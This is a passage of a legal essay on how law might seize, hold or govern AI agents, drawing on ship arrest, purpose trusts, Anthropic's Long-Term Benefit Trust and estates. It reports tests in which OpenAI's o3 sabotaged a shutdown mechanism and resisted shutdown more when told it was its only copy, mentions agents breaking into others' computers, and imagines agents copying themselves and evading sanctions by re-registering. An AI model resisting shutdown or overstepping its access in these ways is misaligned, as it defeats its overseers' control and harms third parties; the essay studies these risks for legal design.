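Egyptian authorities detained the cargo ship Aman at the port of Adabiya, near Suez, in July 2017 because its safety equipment and classification certificates had expired. The problem should have been easy to fix, but the owners were short of money and abandoned the ship. While the captain was ashore, a local court named the chief officer, a Syrian called Mohammed Aisha, as the ship's legal guardian, which meant he could not leave. The rest of the crew gradually went home, and by late 2019 Aisha was living on board alone, without power. He got home in April 2021, after a seafarers' union found someone to replace him as guardian.

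In effect, an unpaid sailor bore the cost of custody. The 1999 convention gives other people some reason to step in, because anyone who pays to preserve an abandoned ship or maintain its crew can arrest the ship for those costs. A port that pays to remove or destroy the ship has a claim too, though by then the ship may no longer exist. Under the American rules, a custodian cannot sell or scrap an arrested ship on its own authority. It must ask the court for a sale, and the buyer may then scrap the ship. The system works badly when the ship is worth less than the cost of keeping it, since no private claimant gains from forcing a sale.

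Abandoned software should be easier to look after than an abandoned ship. A paused agent has no crew to feed and cannot run aground, and storing its files costs very little. If the court wants the agent to keep running, someone has to pay for the servers and monitor it, which brings the cost closer to that of keeping a ship. It would still be unclear who may delete the agent. A port eventually has to deal with an abandoned ship because it takes up a berth, but a stored agent could sit untouched for decades unless a statute gave someone the authority to delete it.

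### The Seaeye Leopard

Admiralty arrest normally requires a ship or something connected with one, such as cargo. Carey's *Can a Remotely-Operated Underwater Vehicle (ROV) Be Arrested?* describes how an Australian court applied this limit to a robot. A company called Guardian Offshore had arrested a Saab Seaeye Leopard, an underwater vehicle for surveying and repairing seabed pipelines. A larger vessel lowered the Leopard into the water, where it stayed on a tether while a pilot on the vessel steered it. The Federal Court of Australia held that the Leopard was not a "ship" under the country's Admiralty Act and set aside the arrest.

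The court ruled on one tethered vehicle, so the case does not settle whether the definition covers a crewless cargo ship that crosses oceans by itself. But if a robot that works at sea can fall outside the definition, a judge is very unlikely to extend it to a booking agent on a rented server. A legislature would have to create the power to arrest software.

American legislators could reuse much of the existing procedure. The *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* allow a suit in rem whenever a federal statute provides for a maritime action in rem or an analogous proceeding. For intangible property, the officer leaves the papers with whoever owes or controls it, and the court can order that person to pay it into court. Under the Northern District of New York's *Admiralty Rules* (2023), serving the warrant is enough to arrest intangible property, and the person in control has 14 days to explain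 why it should not be handed over to the court. For property other than a ship and what is on board, the court can also appoint someone other than a marshal to carry out the warrant, so an engineer could do it for software.

### What a court would seize

An AI agent has no single part that corresponds to a hull. It typically consists of a model, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, together with instructions, stored memory, and access to tools and accounts. A court could try to seize several different things:

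| Thing seized | What the seizure achieves | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | The court holds a copy of the model | Other copies keep running, and the weights may belong to a developer with many other customers |
| Running instance | That copy of the agent stops | The operator can start another within minutes |
| Credentials (passwords and digital keys) | The agent loses access to particular services | It may hold other keys or open new accounts |
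| Bank or payment account | The court has money to pay victims | The account may be empty |
| Rented computing | The agent stops until it finds another server | Unused server time has little resale value |
| Registration | Systems that check the register refuse to deal with the agent | Many systems may not check |

An AI agent's bank account comes closest to a ship as security for a debt. The court can serve an order on the bank, which has an address and will normally obey, without having to find the agent. A running instance of an AI model is much harder to locate. Under the American rules, an officer can serve an admiralty warrant only within the court's district, but the chips that handle a single conversation with a model may be on several continents.

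A ship needs hours to leave port, but an agent could empty its account seconds after detecting a lawsuit. Arresting an agent without a prior hearing is therefore even more useful to the claimant than it is with ships, and the owner's right to a prompt hearing afterwards is also more important.

### The copying problem

When a marshal holds a ship, nobody else can sail it, but seizing one copy of a program does not stop anyone from using the other copies. A court that wants to act against "the agent" therefore has to decide which copies count as that agent.

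*How to Count AIs*, by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, divides this problem into two. "Thin" identification connects each action of an AI system to the human responsible for it. "Thick" identification sorts AI systems into separate, lasting units, each with a stable and coherent set of goals. The paper illustrates both with a story set in 2030. An AI assistant offers to speed up a user's home internet, and the user accepts. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out small open-source models to survey the neighbourhood. Three months later, FBI agents come to the door because the household has been using a defence contractor's network. The small models no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the agent that approved the connection.

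With thin identification, the victim would know whom to sue. In the story, the defendant might be the user, a company whose service the agents consulted, or a stranger who set a trap for them. Thick identification would let a court determine which of the AI systems to punish or restrain. Arbel and colleagues think the law will need to do this because an operator can take reasonable care and still fail to predict what an agent will do. Making the operator pay does not prevent the harm in such a case, but an agent that could lose its own resources might avoid causing it.

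Punishment of this kind works only if it falls on the right agent. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna always gets the blame for what either twin does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. If each twin is content as long as either succeeds, Anna will happily confess to everything and hand her money to Betty. A court should treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second, so it has to know what they want.

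An AI agent's goals are hard to determine. Two copies may behave alike while pursuing different goals, and researchers cannot yet reliably read an agent's goals from its weights. An agent might also receive new weights, instructions and memory in a single week, and its goals might change with them, whereas a repaired ship still has a hull and a register entry that identify it.

There is a little evidence on how AI models treat their copies. Arbel and colleagues cite 2025 tests by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the researchers told models that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again if shut down, the models that already resisted shutdown did so more often. Arbel and colleagues infer that some models care about their copies in a self-interested way. This seems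 plausible, but the models may instead have reacted to the more dramatic wording. These were also older models, and a court would need to know about the particular agent in front of it.

The need for thick identification depends on what the arrest is for. To secure a debt, a court needs an asset and a rule that connects the asset to the harm. It can freeze an account linked to the agent without deciding whether seventeen copies are one agent or seventeen. To prevent further damage, the court has to reach every copy that might continue it. It could order the operator and the hosting company to halt everything that runs with the same instructions and memory, though this would also stop some harmless copies. Thick identification is indispensable mainly for deterring the agent itself, the most speculative of the three purposes. Arbel and colleagues would achieve thick identification by having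 AI agents act through a new kind of company.

### A registered title to operate

Leibo and colleagues suggest a way to avoid deciding which copy to seize. AI agents could be required to register before taking part in the economy. Each agent would have a registered title, which would serve as its legal address and represent its right to operate. After a judgment against the agent, the court would seize the title. Copies of the files could still exist, but none could lawfully do business under that title.

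The title would need gatekeepers to enforce it. The companies that host the underlying models could check an agent's credentials and consult a list of sanctioned agents before serving it. Banks and other agents could refuse to deal with an agent that has lost its title, and would risk sanctions themselves if they dealt with it. Leibo and colleagues compare the result to medieval outlawry, in which a court withdrew the law's protection from a wrongdoer. They accept that some outlawed agents would move into the informal economy. An agent built on a model that anyone can download could do this most easily, since it doesn't need a hosting company that would check its credentials.

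An agent could also try to return under a new name. Leibo and colleagues compare this to a "phoenix company", which leaves its debts behind and reopens as a new business. Their proposed safeguards include linking the title to the operator's verified identity, recording which agent created which, and putting new agents from a sanctioned operator on probation. Registrars could also inspect the agent's code. These measures are mostly thin identification. They would work fairly well against an operator who is on file, but less well against one who can use somebody else's identity.

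An agent's title is much weaker security for a debt than a ship. A court can sell a ship because other people want to buy it, but a stranger has little reason to buy an agent's title, except perhaps to trade on the agent's good name. Leibo and colleagues are wary of a market in identities and suggest making them non-transferable, so that an agent's reputation stays attached to it. In that case, the court could not sell the title at all. Seizing the title can still pressure the operator, who might pay to get it back, but only up to the cost of replacing it. An operator who owes $400,000 and can register a new agent for $500 will probably abandon the old one. Leibo and colleagues also propose that each agent's registration carry a financial stake, which the agent would forfeit for violations. With a stake of $50,000, the victim in this example would recover $50,000 from the stake and nothing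 from the seizure.

The registered title is therefore closer to an inspector's detention than to a creditor's arrest. It is useful because it gives a regulator one entry to suspend instead of an unknown number of copies to find. It could also help with ownerless agents. An agent would presumably have registered while its owner was alive, so if the owner died or stopped responding, the registrar could suspend the title before the agent harmed anyone. Suspending the title doesn't require anyone to be willing to buy it.

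### When thousands of people depend on the system

Arresting a ship can hurt people who had no part in the dispute, such as merchants waiting for their cargo. Some courts try to limit this harm. Under a local rule in the Northern District of Ohio, the custodian must not interfere with loading, unloading or the ship's other normal operations unless safe custody requires it.

An arrested AI agent could affect far more people. Suppose an agent handles appointments for 3,000 clinics and a former supplier has it arrested over an unpaid bill of $60,000. An operator with money would post a bond, perhaps within a day. The clinics would still lose a day's bookings, and none of the arrest rules would compensate them. The claimant's security under the 1999 convention covers only the defendant's losses. The clinics could look to their contracts with the operator, but many software contracts exclude liability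 for interruptions. If they sued the supplier for negligence, their claim might fail because their losses would be purely financial, under the same rule that defeated the longshoremen's claim after the Baltimore bridge collapse.

If the agent is ownerless, perhaps nobody will post a bond, and the interruption could last for months. The clinics might be willing to post one together, but the American rules give the right to defend the property to its owners and people entitled to possess it, and customers are usually neither. A statute could let users post the bond and keep the agent running while the case continues.

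In a dispute about money, the court could also leave the agent running and take its income. Admiralty courts do something like this with freight, by ordering whoever holds the payment to deposit it in court. The clinics would keep their appointments, and their monthly fees would build up until they covered the supplier's $60,000. The court would have to let the agent pay for its servers, or the service would stop anyway.

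That approach is no use when the agent is dangerous. If it is leaking patient records, someone has to stop it, and the clinics must manage without it. Leibo and colleagues compare an AI agent embedded in critical infrastructure to a bank that is too big to fail, and argue that legal personhood would give the government a clear place to intervene. But a regulator who can suspend an agent with one entry in a register may still hesitate if hospitals or payment systems would stop as well. Requiring operators of such agents to maintain a tested backup, such as staff who can take bookings by telephone, would make a suspension less disruptive and so easier to order. Operators would pay for the backup in advance and probably pass the expense on to the clinics through higher fees.

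## Charitable trusts and trusts for a purpose

Arresting an AI agent only stops it while a lawsuit lasts, whereas a trust can provide someone to run it for the next thirty years, pay for its servers and decide when to retire it. The trust's founder gives property to a trustee, who must use it as the founder directed, even after the founder dies.

### Owning property for someone else

The founder of a trust, called the settlor, transfers property to a trustee. In an ordinary trust, the trustee must use the property for particular people, the beneficiaries. Suppose a widow transfers $300,000 to her brother on trust for her two children. The brother becomes the legal owner, so he opens the account, signs the contracts and chooses the investments. He may not spend the money on himself. If he does, the children can sue him, and a court can make him repay it from his own savings or replace him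 as trustee.

The children's rights also bind outsiders. If the brother goes bankrupt, his creditors cannot take the $300,000, and the widow's later creditors usually cannot either. Kades's *Anti Trusts* describes the trust as a separate legal "box" for property and regards this separation as the source of the trust's power. The maritime lien does something similar for a ship, but a trust can hold almost anything, including servers, software licences and bank accounts.

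Because of this separation, Kades counts trusts as legal persons in substance, much like companies. *Should Trusts Be Legal Persons?* (Hofri-Winogradow, 2026) explains that trust law in common-law countries traditionally treats a trust as a relationship rather than a person, although tax law and the rules on who can sue often treat it as if it were one. The traditional view would be enough for AI, because an AI system in a trust has an owner, the trustee, and neither the system nor the trust has to become a legal person. A court can also appoint a new trustee when the old one dies or disappears, so the system does not become ownerless. But somebody has to put the system in trust beforehand, which people who abandon their agents are unlikely to have done.

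### Morice v Bishop of Durham

Beneficiaries can go to court if a trustee cheats them, but when a trust has no beneficiaries, there may be nobody who can. English judges faced this problem in *Morice v Bishop of Durham* (1804), over a will that left property to the bishop to spend on "benevolence and liberality". Those words cover more than charity, since a present to a rich friend is also generous. The court held the trust void, and the property went to the next of kin. On appeal the following year, the court explained that judges must be able to review how a trustee runs a trust and order a remedy for mismanagement.

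Under the "beneficiary principle", which Brown and Iwobi discuss in *Private purpose trusts in England and Wales*, a trust that is not charitable must have identifiable people who can enforce it. The playwright George Bernard Shaw left money on trust to create a 40-letter alphabet, but the trust failed in 1957 because it was neither charitable nor for identifiable people. If an English programmer left £200,000 to a friend on trust to keep a chatbot running, that trust would probably fail too, and the money would go to whoever was next in line to inherit.

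Scholars disagree about how old and how firm the rule is. Brown and Iwobi cite a count of 65 cases in which English courts upheld purpose trusts, 52 of them decided by the higher courts. David Hayton, a leading writer on trusts, reads *Morice* as requiring only that somebody can enforce the trust, whether or not that person benefits from it. Paul Matthews replies that the case was mainly about vague purposes, and he finds the beneficiary rule stated more clearly in a 1949 decision. On Hayton's reading, a settlor could solve the problem by naming someone to enforce the trust in court.

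### Public purposes

Charitable trusts have never needed identifiable beneficiaries. A charitable trust serves a purpose that benefits the public, such as education or the relief of poverty, and the attorney general can sue the trustee on the public's behalf. It can last indefinitely, while most other English trusts must end within 125 years.

Over centuries, a trust's purpose may become impossible or pointless. Courts then use a power called cy pres, from the Norman French for "as near as possible", to redirect the property to a similar purpose. *Jackson v. Phillips* (1867) concerned money left to campaign against slavery. American slavery had ended by then, so the highest court of Massachusetts directed the money towards educating the people who had been freed.

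A charity could own an AI system just as it can own a building. Suppose a trust runs a system that gives tenants free legal advice. If tenants stop using it, a court could apply cy pres to redirect the servers and the money to another housing service. This would preserve the charity's purpose but not the system. The trustee may even have a duty to switch the system off as soon as a better one is available, because the trust's money is meant to help tenants.

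Supervision is the weak point of charitable trusts. Nancy McLaughlin, whose work Hirsch (2026) discusses in *Muddled Charity Law*, argues that donors should be able to sue charities because attorneys general do not oversee them adequately. Traditionally, donors have no say after making a gift. The Uniform Trust Code, a model statute in force in 36 US states, lets the settlor of a charitable trust enforce it, and a few states extend similar rights to surviving spouses or descendants. McLaughlin finds that these rights have not led to excessive litigation.

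Donors, however, would be a limited safeguard for a charity's AI system. A donor may notice that the trustee has spent the housing money on something else, but is less likely to notice that the system has started giving tenants wrong advice about eviction. The tenants would notice, but members of the public who benefit from a charity generally cannot sue to enforce the trust. A tenant who loses a home because of the advice might have a negligence claim, but only after the harm is done.

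### Pets, graves and other private purposes

English courts made a few exceptions to the beneficiary principle for purposes that matter to one person but do little for the public, chiefly looking after particular animals and maintaining graves. The trustee may carry out the settlor's wishes, but nobody can compel the trustee to do so. *Purpose Trusts*, a guide for will writers, says these trusts can usually last no more than 21 years. That is long enough for a cat or a dog, but the guide advises owners of tortoises, which can live longer, to make other arrangements.

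American legislatures went further, and almost every state has a statute that makes trusts for pets enforceable. *America Gets What it Wants* attributes the rapid acceptance of these trusts partly to people's emotional bond with their animals, and suggests that the same pattern may help predict how trusts will develop. King's *The Evolution of Purpose Trusts* describes how the American purpose trust grew out of the pet trust, spread to other kinds of property, and came to last longer than the original limits of 21 to 25 years.

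A pet owner can also provide for an animal without relying on a statute. Rounds's *Trusts for pets* describes a trust that pays a human beneficiary a fixed annual sum on condition that the beneficiary takes in the animal and looks after it. This is an ordinary trust because the carer can sue for the money. The same arrangement would work for an AI system. For example, a grandchild could receive $5,000 a year for keeping it running. But the carer's interest is in the payments, so somebody still has to check on the pet or the system.

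The Uniform Trust Code's general rule is that a trust for a non-charitable purpose can be enforced for no more than 21 years, though states that adopt the code can choose a different number. The settlor can name an enforcer, a person with legal standing to make the trustee carry out the purpose, and a court can appoint one if the settlor does not. The court can also release any money the purpose does not require. Delaware, South Dakota and the Cayman Islands allow purpose trusts that last forever. The Cayman Islands' 1997 statute on special trusts became a model for other places that wanted to replace beneficiaries with enforcers.

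Scotland adopted a version of the Cayman scheme in the Trusts and Succession (Scotland) Act 2024, which Brown and Iwobi describe in detail. The Act calls the enforcer a "supervisor", who has much the same rights as a beneficiary, including the right to inspect the trust's documents and go to court, but may not also be a trustee. Anyone else with an interest in the purpose can also apply to the court. The court has a power very close to cy pres, but for private purposes. If the purpose becomes impossible, unlawful, contrary to public policy or unsuited to changed circumstances, the court can apply the property to another purpose in the spirit of the original.

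| Type of trust | Who can enforce it | Time limit | If the purpose fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Charitable trust | Attorney general; the settlor too in many US states | None | Court redirects the property |
| Purpose trust under the Uniform Trust Code | Enforcer named by the settlor or appointed by a court | Usually 21 years | Property normally returns to the settlor or the settlor's successors |
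| Scottish private purpose trust | Supervisor, or anyone with an interest in the purpose | None | Court can redirect the property |

The law professor Alexandra Braun criticised the Scottish scheme before it became law. One of her objections is that nothing in it penalises a supervisor who fails to act. Supervisors are fiduciaries, legally bound to use their powers for another's benefit or for a stated purpose, but when a trust has no beneficiaries it is unclear who could complain about them. Appointing a supervisor to enforce the trust may therefore only raise the question of who enforces the supervisor's duties. Braun also warns of funds that in effect have no owner, because neither the settlor's creditors nor the trustee's can reach them and there is no beneficiary whose creditors could. Brown and Iwobi think the court's power to redirect a failed purpose answers some of this criticism.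 That power would not help if the trust worked as the settlor intended and the supervisor simply lost interest.

### Property, purpose or trustee

An AI system can have three roles in a trust. It can be trust property that the trustee uses for someone else, like the system that advises tenants. Keeping it running can be the purpose of the trust, as caring for a dog is the purpose of a pet trust. Or it can be the trustee and make the decisions itself.

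Whether an AI system is a trust's property or its purpose matters most when somebody wants to switch it off. A trustee who holds the system as property for a group of clinics can normally replace it with something cheaper, but doing so would breach the trust if the trust's purpose were to maintain that particular system. The system does not need to be a legal person in either role. An AI trustee, however, would need at least part of a person's legal capacity, because a trustee has to own property and go to court.

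### A trust to maintain an AI companion

Leibo and colleagues give the example of a family that consults an AI system trained on a dead matriarch's diaries and messages, which shows why someone might want a trust of this kind. The family could easily be as attached to the system as an owner is to a pet. The matriarch could leave money in her will for a trustee to keep the system running.

In *Trust Law's Beneficiary Problem*, Crawford (2026) writes that American law most likely permits trusts to maintain AI companions in perpetuity. It already permits trusts for animals, for cryopreserved human remains and for other purposes that benefit no identifiable person. Crawford argues that the beneficiary rule was a way to ensure that someone with a legal claim was watching the trustee, rather than a theory of what trusts are for. Once legislatures allowed enforcers to watch the trustee instead,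 little stopped a settlor from choosing a machine as the object of the trust.

This explanation fits *Morice* well, because the court worried about losing control of the trustee. The prediction about perpetual AI trusts depends more on where the settlor lives. Pet statutes refer to animals, so a trust for an AI companion would probably fall under the general rule for purpose trusts. In a state that uses the Uniform Trust Code's limit, the trust would become unenforceable after 21 years. Delaware has no such limit. English courts would probably not allow the trust unless they extended the exceptions for pets and graves.

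Crawford criticizes trust law's move from protecting beneficiaries to carrying out settlors' wishes, arguing that it pushes aside people with enforceable rights and gives trustees too much discretion. The move also raises a question of distribution, because wealthy people can keep resources committed to their private projects long after they die. Crawford would rename purpose trusts and treat them as a separate category, with stricter duties for trustees, more oversight, time limits, and caps on the resources the trusts can tie up. Crawford's *Fiduciary Governance Without Beneficiaries* (2026) raises a similar concern about trusts for unborn entities that may never become identifiable beneficiaries. If proxies enforce such a trust and its affairs are kept private, the trustee no longer answers to the person for whom the power supposedly exists.

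The case for time limits and caps is stronger for AI companions than for pets. A trust for a dog ends when the dog dies, but an AI system has no natural lifespan, so a perpetual trust for one would end only when the money ran out or the purpose failed. If the system costs $5,000 a year to run and the trust earns 3 per cent a year after inflation, about $77,000 would maintain the system for 21 years, and about $167,000 would maintain it for ever. If the matriarch left $500,000, the trust would hold about $6.6 million in today's money after a century, all of it reserved for one chatbot. Under the 21-year rule, a court could release about $423,000 of the original sum at the start.

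It may also be unclear what the trustee has to maintain. A dog stays the same dog throughout its life, but a developer might withdraw the model behind the matriarch's system after six years, leaving the trustee to transfer the stored diaries and conversations to a newer model that talks differently. One grandchild might think this keeps the system alive, while another might think it replaces the system. The trust deed, the document that sets out the terms, could settle the matter by defining the purpose as preserving the records and offering the family a system based on them. If the deed named a particular model, the trust would probably fail as soon as nobody could run that model.

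Crawford's argument doesn't depend on whether the companion has feelings. An enforcer makes the trustee carry out the settlor's purpose, while a guardian represents a being with interests of its own. If AI systems do turn out to have such interests, a purpose trust would protect those interests only where they happened to match the deed. If the deed required a system to be kept running and this made it suffer, no one would have the role of objecting on its behalf.

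### Could an AI system be the trustee?

In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, Solum (1992) imagines a program becoming a trustee in three stages. At first, the program helps a human trustee to invest, pay beneficiaries and file tax returns, but the human makes the final decisions. Later, settlors find that trusts do better when the human does not interfere, so they instruct trustees to follow the program's investment advice. The human now nominally runs thousands of trusts and spends almost no time on any of them. Finally, a settlor who wants to save the human's fee, or fears embezzlement, names the program as trustee.

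The law could accommodate the first two stages without much difficulty. Trustees may not freely delegate their responsibilities to other people, but Solum thought a court would probably treat the program as an instrument, or even as part of the trust's terms. The last stage would need new law, because American trust law accepts only human beings, governments and companies as trustees.

One objection is that an AI system could not be held responsible. A careless trustee has to compensate the trust, and a dishonest one can go to prison. Solum answered that the system could buy insurance against carelessness, perhaps more cheaply than a human could. Punishment for dishonesty is meant partly to deter theft, and the program in the story could not steal. Solum conceded that the answer is less comfortable under other theories of punishment, such as those based on what a wrongdoer deserves.

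The reply about theft is less convincing now. Solum acknowledged in a footnote that a sufficiently complex system might commit a crime on its own initiative, and in 2026 agents broke into other organisations' computers, acts that would be crimes if a person did them intentionally. A settlor could no longer assume that an AI trustee is incapable of misusing the money. Insurance is still a reasonable answer to the compensation problem if the policy covers deliberate acts by the system, but many insurers might refuse to cover them.

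Another objection is that an AI trustee may lack the judgment the role requires. If a settlor directs the trustee to invest in Imperial Russian bonds and a revolution then makes them worthless, the trustee should notice and ask a court for permission to depart from the deed. Solum imagined a program that kept buying the bonds, treating their low prices as bargains. A trustee may also have to be fair between a widow who needs income now and children who will inherit what is left, or decide whether to settle a lawsuit. In 1992, Solum did not expect computers to handle complex new situations any time soon. Today's AI agents can read a deed, recognise that an investment has collapsed and look for alternatives, so the objection is now mostly about how reliably they do this.

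A settlor could keep the hardest decisions from the AI system by naming a human substitute to take over in a crisis. Some critics would say the substitute was the real trustee all along. Solum disagreed, because the AI system might run thousands of trusts for years without the human ever doing anything. Similarly, if a friend looks after a trust on the understanding that a lawyer will step in if trouble arises, and none does, people would still call the friend the trustee.

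This is a fair point about ordinary speech, but ordinary speech is a weak basis for legal status. *Tool or Colleague?* criticises a related step in Solum's article, from the usefulness of treating AI systems as if they had intentions to a possible claim to constitutional rights. The essay quotes the philosopher Mary Midgley, who thought that nothing can be both a tool and a colleague. Her remark is relevant to trusts because an AI trustee could have an owner. Solum assumed that the owner might be a company and compared it to the shareholders of a corporate trustee. Shareholders can replace directors, but they can't directly change what a director believes. The owner of an AI trustee could retrain it to favour the owner's investment products, and the beneficiaries might never find out.

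Existing law has only one grade of trustee, so an AI system would have to be competent to run any trust or be excluded. A legislature could create a limited-purpose trustee for simple trusts, but Solum thought it should not do so if every unexpected lawsuit would leave the trust with no one able to handle it. The human substitute would solve that problem, but would have to keep informed about trusts that seldom needed help. A settlor can get most of the savings at the middle stage of Solum's scenario, in which a human or company remains the trustee and relies on the program.

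### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, the large AI developer that makes the Claude models, has already set up a purpose trust under Delaware law, called the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who worked on the trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers, described its design in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trust has no beneficiaries, and its purpose matches the company's stated mission of developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The trustees hold a special class of stock, Class T, which has very little investment value but lets them elect directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* adds that the design insulates the five trustees from any financial interest in the company.

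The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors after consulting the company. The company can enforce the trust, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough. These are odd enforcers, because the trustees are most useful when they resist pressure from the company or its investors. In Morley and colleagues' account, nobody has the job of suing on behalf of humanity. An attorney general would have a comparable job if the trust were charitable.

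Anthropic began the process of offering its shares to the public by filing its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US securities regulator on 26 October 2026. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report on the filing, the trust keeps the power to elect a majority of the board, while the seven co-founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on certain other matters. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, counts five classes of stock, only one of which was for sale. Public shareholders therefore cannot vote out the directors the trust elects.

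The trust has four of the seven board seats, but it cannot fill all of them freely. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the trust's candidate for one designated seat and put the decision to an employee vote. KSL reports that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on that committee. In late October the trust had one vacancy and four members: Neil Shah, who chairs it, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, the national security expert Richard Fontaine and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the share sale to put more pressure on the structure.

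It is hard to judge how securely the trust holds its power. In the 2023 design, a large enough majority of stockholders could amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found no such override in the company's certificate of incorporation shortly before the filing and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. If the override survives and the founders' votes count towards it, outside shareholders could not use it without the support of at least some of the founders.

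The more important limitation for the legal status of AI systems is that this trust governs a developer, which owns the models. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, according to the filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Trustees who wanted to withdraw a dangerous model would have to persuade the directors or replace them, which is far too slow for an emergency. They do get advance notice of some decisions, and loops gives the transfer of a sufficiently capable model as an example. Someone harmed by a Claude model would sue the company, since the trust has no assets to pay for the damage.

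### Who pays when a trust owns the agent

When a trust owns an AI agent directly, the trustee controls the agent and is also the person to sue. Under the Uniform Trust Code, a victim can sue the trustee as trustee and collect from the trust property. The trustee pays out of personal assets only if personally at fault. Under English law, by contrast, the trustee is personally liable but can recover the money from the trust if the trustee acted properly.

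Suppose an engineer on the trustee's staff carelessly gives an AI agent access to a customer's accounts, and the agent causes a $400,000 loss. The trust holds $150,000. Under the American rule, the customer collects only the $150,000 if the trustee hired and supervised the engineer with reasonable care. If the trustee ignored repeated warnings about the engineer, the customer can also pursue the trustee for the other $250,000. The customer still has to show that somebody was careless, so a trust doesn't close the responsibility gap.

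A settlor also decides how much money goes into the trust, and could give a risky agent very little. Compulsory insurance would deal with this, as it would for an agent that a victim could sue like a ship. Braun's worry about unowned funds applies when a settlor puts in too much. An operator could move $5 million into a perpetual trust to maintain a favourite agent and then lose a lawsuit over something else. Courts can undo transfers meant to cheat creditors, but if the operator made the transfer honestly, the $5 million would probably stay in the trust.

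### A deed that forbids shutdown

A trust-owned system can end when the trustee retires it under the terms of the deed, when a court orders or permits a shutdown, or when the trust's purpose ends. The difficult case is one where the settlor has died and the deed requires the trustee to keep the system running forever.

If an AI system held in trust starts breaking into other people's computers, the trust deed does little to prevent a court or regulator from intervening. A settlor cannot authorise a trustee to break the law, and an order from a court or regulator binds a trustee as it would any other owner. Whoever the owner is, the regulator needs a statute that gives it power over AI systems.

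The problem is harder if no authority has acted yet. A trustee can ask a court for permission to depart from the deed when circumstances have changed, as with the Russian bonds. But courts allow this to rescue the settlor's purpose. Selling worthless bonds protects the people the settlor wanted to help, whereas deleting a system defeats the trust's purpose of keeping it running. A pause is easier to justify because it may save the trust from damages claims that would use up the money for the system's servers.

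A system can also do serious harm without breaking any law. The matriarch's system might encourage a lonely grandson to withdraw from everyone else. If his sister wanted it switched off, the trustee would still have a duty to maintain it, and the enforcer, as a fiduciary for the purpose, would probably have to oppose her. In Scotland the sister might qualify as a person with an interest in the purpose, but the court would ask whether carrying on still reflected what the matriarch generally intended, which is more about the matriarch's wishes than the grandson's welfare.

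A careful settlor could avoid this. The Scottish Act lets a deed appoint a "protector" with power to direct the trustees, which could include the power to order a pause at any time. But a deed can also require the protector's consent before the trustees take specified steps. If those steps included shutdown, the trustees would have to reach the protector first. Legislators could prevent this by voiding any term that delays a safety pause, and by letting the attorney general apply to court for a permanent shutdown. Crawford's time limits would help with the remaining cases, because a bad deed would eventually expire.

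Outsiders also have to know that the trust exists. Trust deeds are usually private, and *Trusts in Court* (Maldonado 2026) describes statutes in a handful of US states that seal trust lawsuits automatically or on request. In San Francisco, where sealing requires a judge's approval, people asked for it in only 8 of 1,431 trust cases between 2014 and 2020, and judges refused most of them. If sealing were automatic, a family could argue in court about whether an AI system was dangerous without the system's other users hearing of it. A public register of trusts that operate AI systems, listing the trustee and whoever can order a pause, would let those users and a regulator know whom to contact.

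## The estate of a dead person

Unlike a trust, an estate does not have to be set up in advance. It arises whenever a person dies owning property or owing money, so an AI agent will usually become part of an estate when the person who runs it dies.

### A name for assets and debts

An estate consists of what a dead person owned and owed. In most common-law systems it is not a legal person, so it cannot be sued. In *Zaboth v. Beall*, the Virginia judge Middleton (1992) dismissed an estate from a personal injury case for this reason. He quoted a Connecticut ruling that an estate is merely a name for the total of someone's assets and liabilities, and concluded that it neither owns nor controls anything. The claimant had to sue the personal representative, who is the executor named in the will or an administrator appointed by the court.

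In *Henson v. Estate of Crow*, the Texas Supreme Court reached the same conclusion even though a lawyer had defended the case in the estate's name through trial. Texas courts sometimes overlook the mistake, however. The National Law Review describes a 2024 appeal in which the court let a judgment in an estate's favour stand because the personal representative had taken part in the case.

Whether an estate is a legal person depends partly on the definition. Kurki describes the jurist Hans Kelsen's view that a legal person is a set of rights and duties, distinct from the human being who has them. An estate would fit that definition rather well. The courts object to treating an estate as a person for a more practical reason, which is that a lawsuit needs a defendant who can receive the papers and obey an order.

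### Hereditas jacens

In Roman law, children under a dead man's legal power became his heirs automatically, but an outsider named in the will had to accept the inheritance. The outsider might well hesitate, since an heir took on the debts as well as the property. Until someone accepted, the inheritance was *hereditas jacens*, an inheritance "lying" without an owner.

A Roman estate often included enslaved people, whom the law treated as property but who did business for their owners. If one of them agreed to buy grain after the owner's death and before the heir accepted the inheritance, it was unclear who had bought it. Some jurists held that acceptance took effect from the moment of death, so the heir had been the buyer all along. Ulpian wrote that the inheritance sustained the legal person of the deceased. Florentinus went further and compared the inheritance to a town, which could act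 in place of a person.

Nineteenth-century German scholars argued over how literally to take these remarks. Some counted the inheritance as a legal person, but Friedrich Carl von Savigny thought the jurists had needed a fiction for a narrow purpose, mainly to make the transactions of enslaved people valid. Savigny's reading seems better, because the Romans did not give the inheritance the general capacities of a person. An AI agent that keeps trading after its owner dies raises almost the same question as the grain purchase, and the Roman solutions did not require the trader to have any legal standing.

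Modern law mostly avoids a gap in ownership after a death. Under the Uniform Probate Code, a model statute that more than a dozen US states have adopted, property passes at the moment of death to the heirs or the people named in the will, subject to creditors' claims. In England, if someone dies without a will, the property goes first to the Public Trustee, an official who holds it until a court appoints an administrator but has no duty to look after it. A dead person's AI agent therefore has a legal owner but may have nobody in charge of it.

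### From appointment to closing

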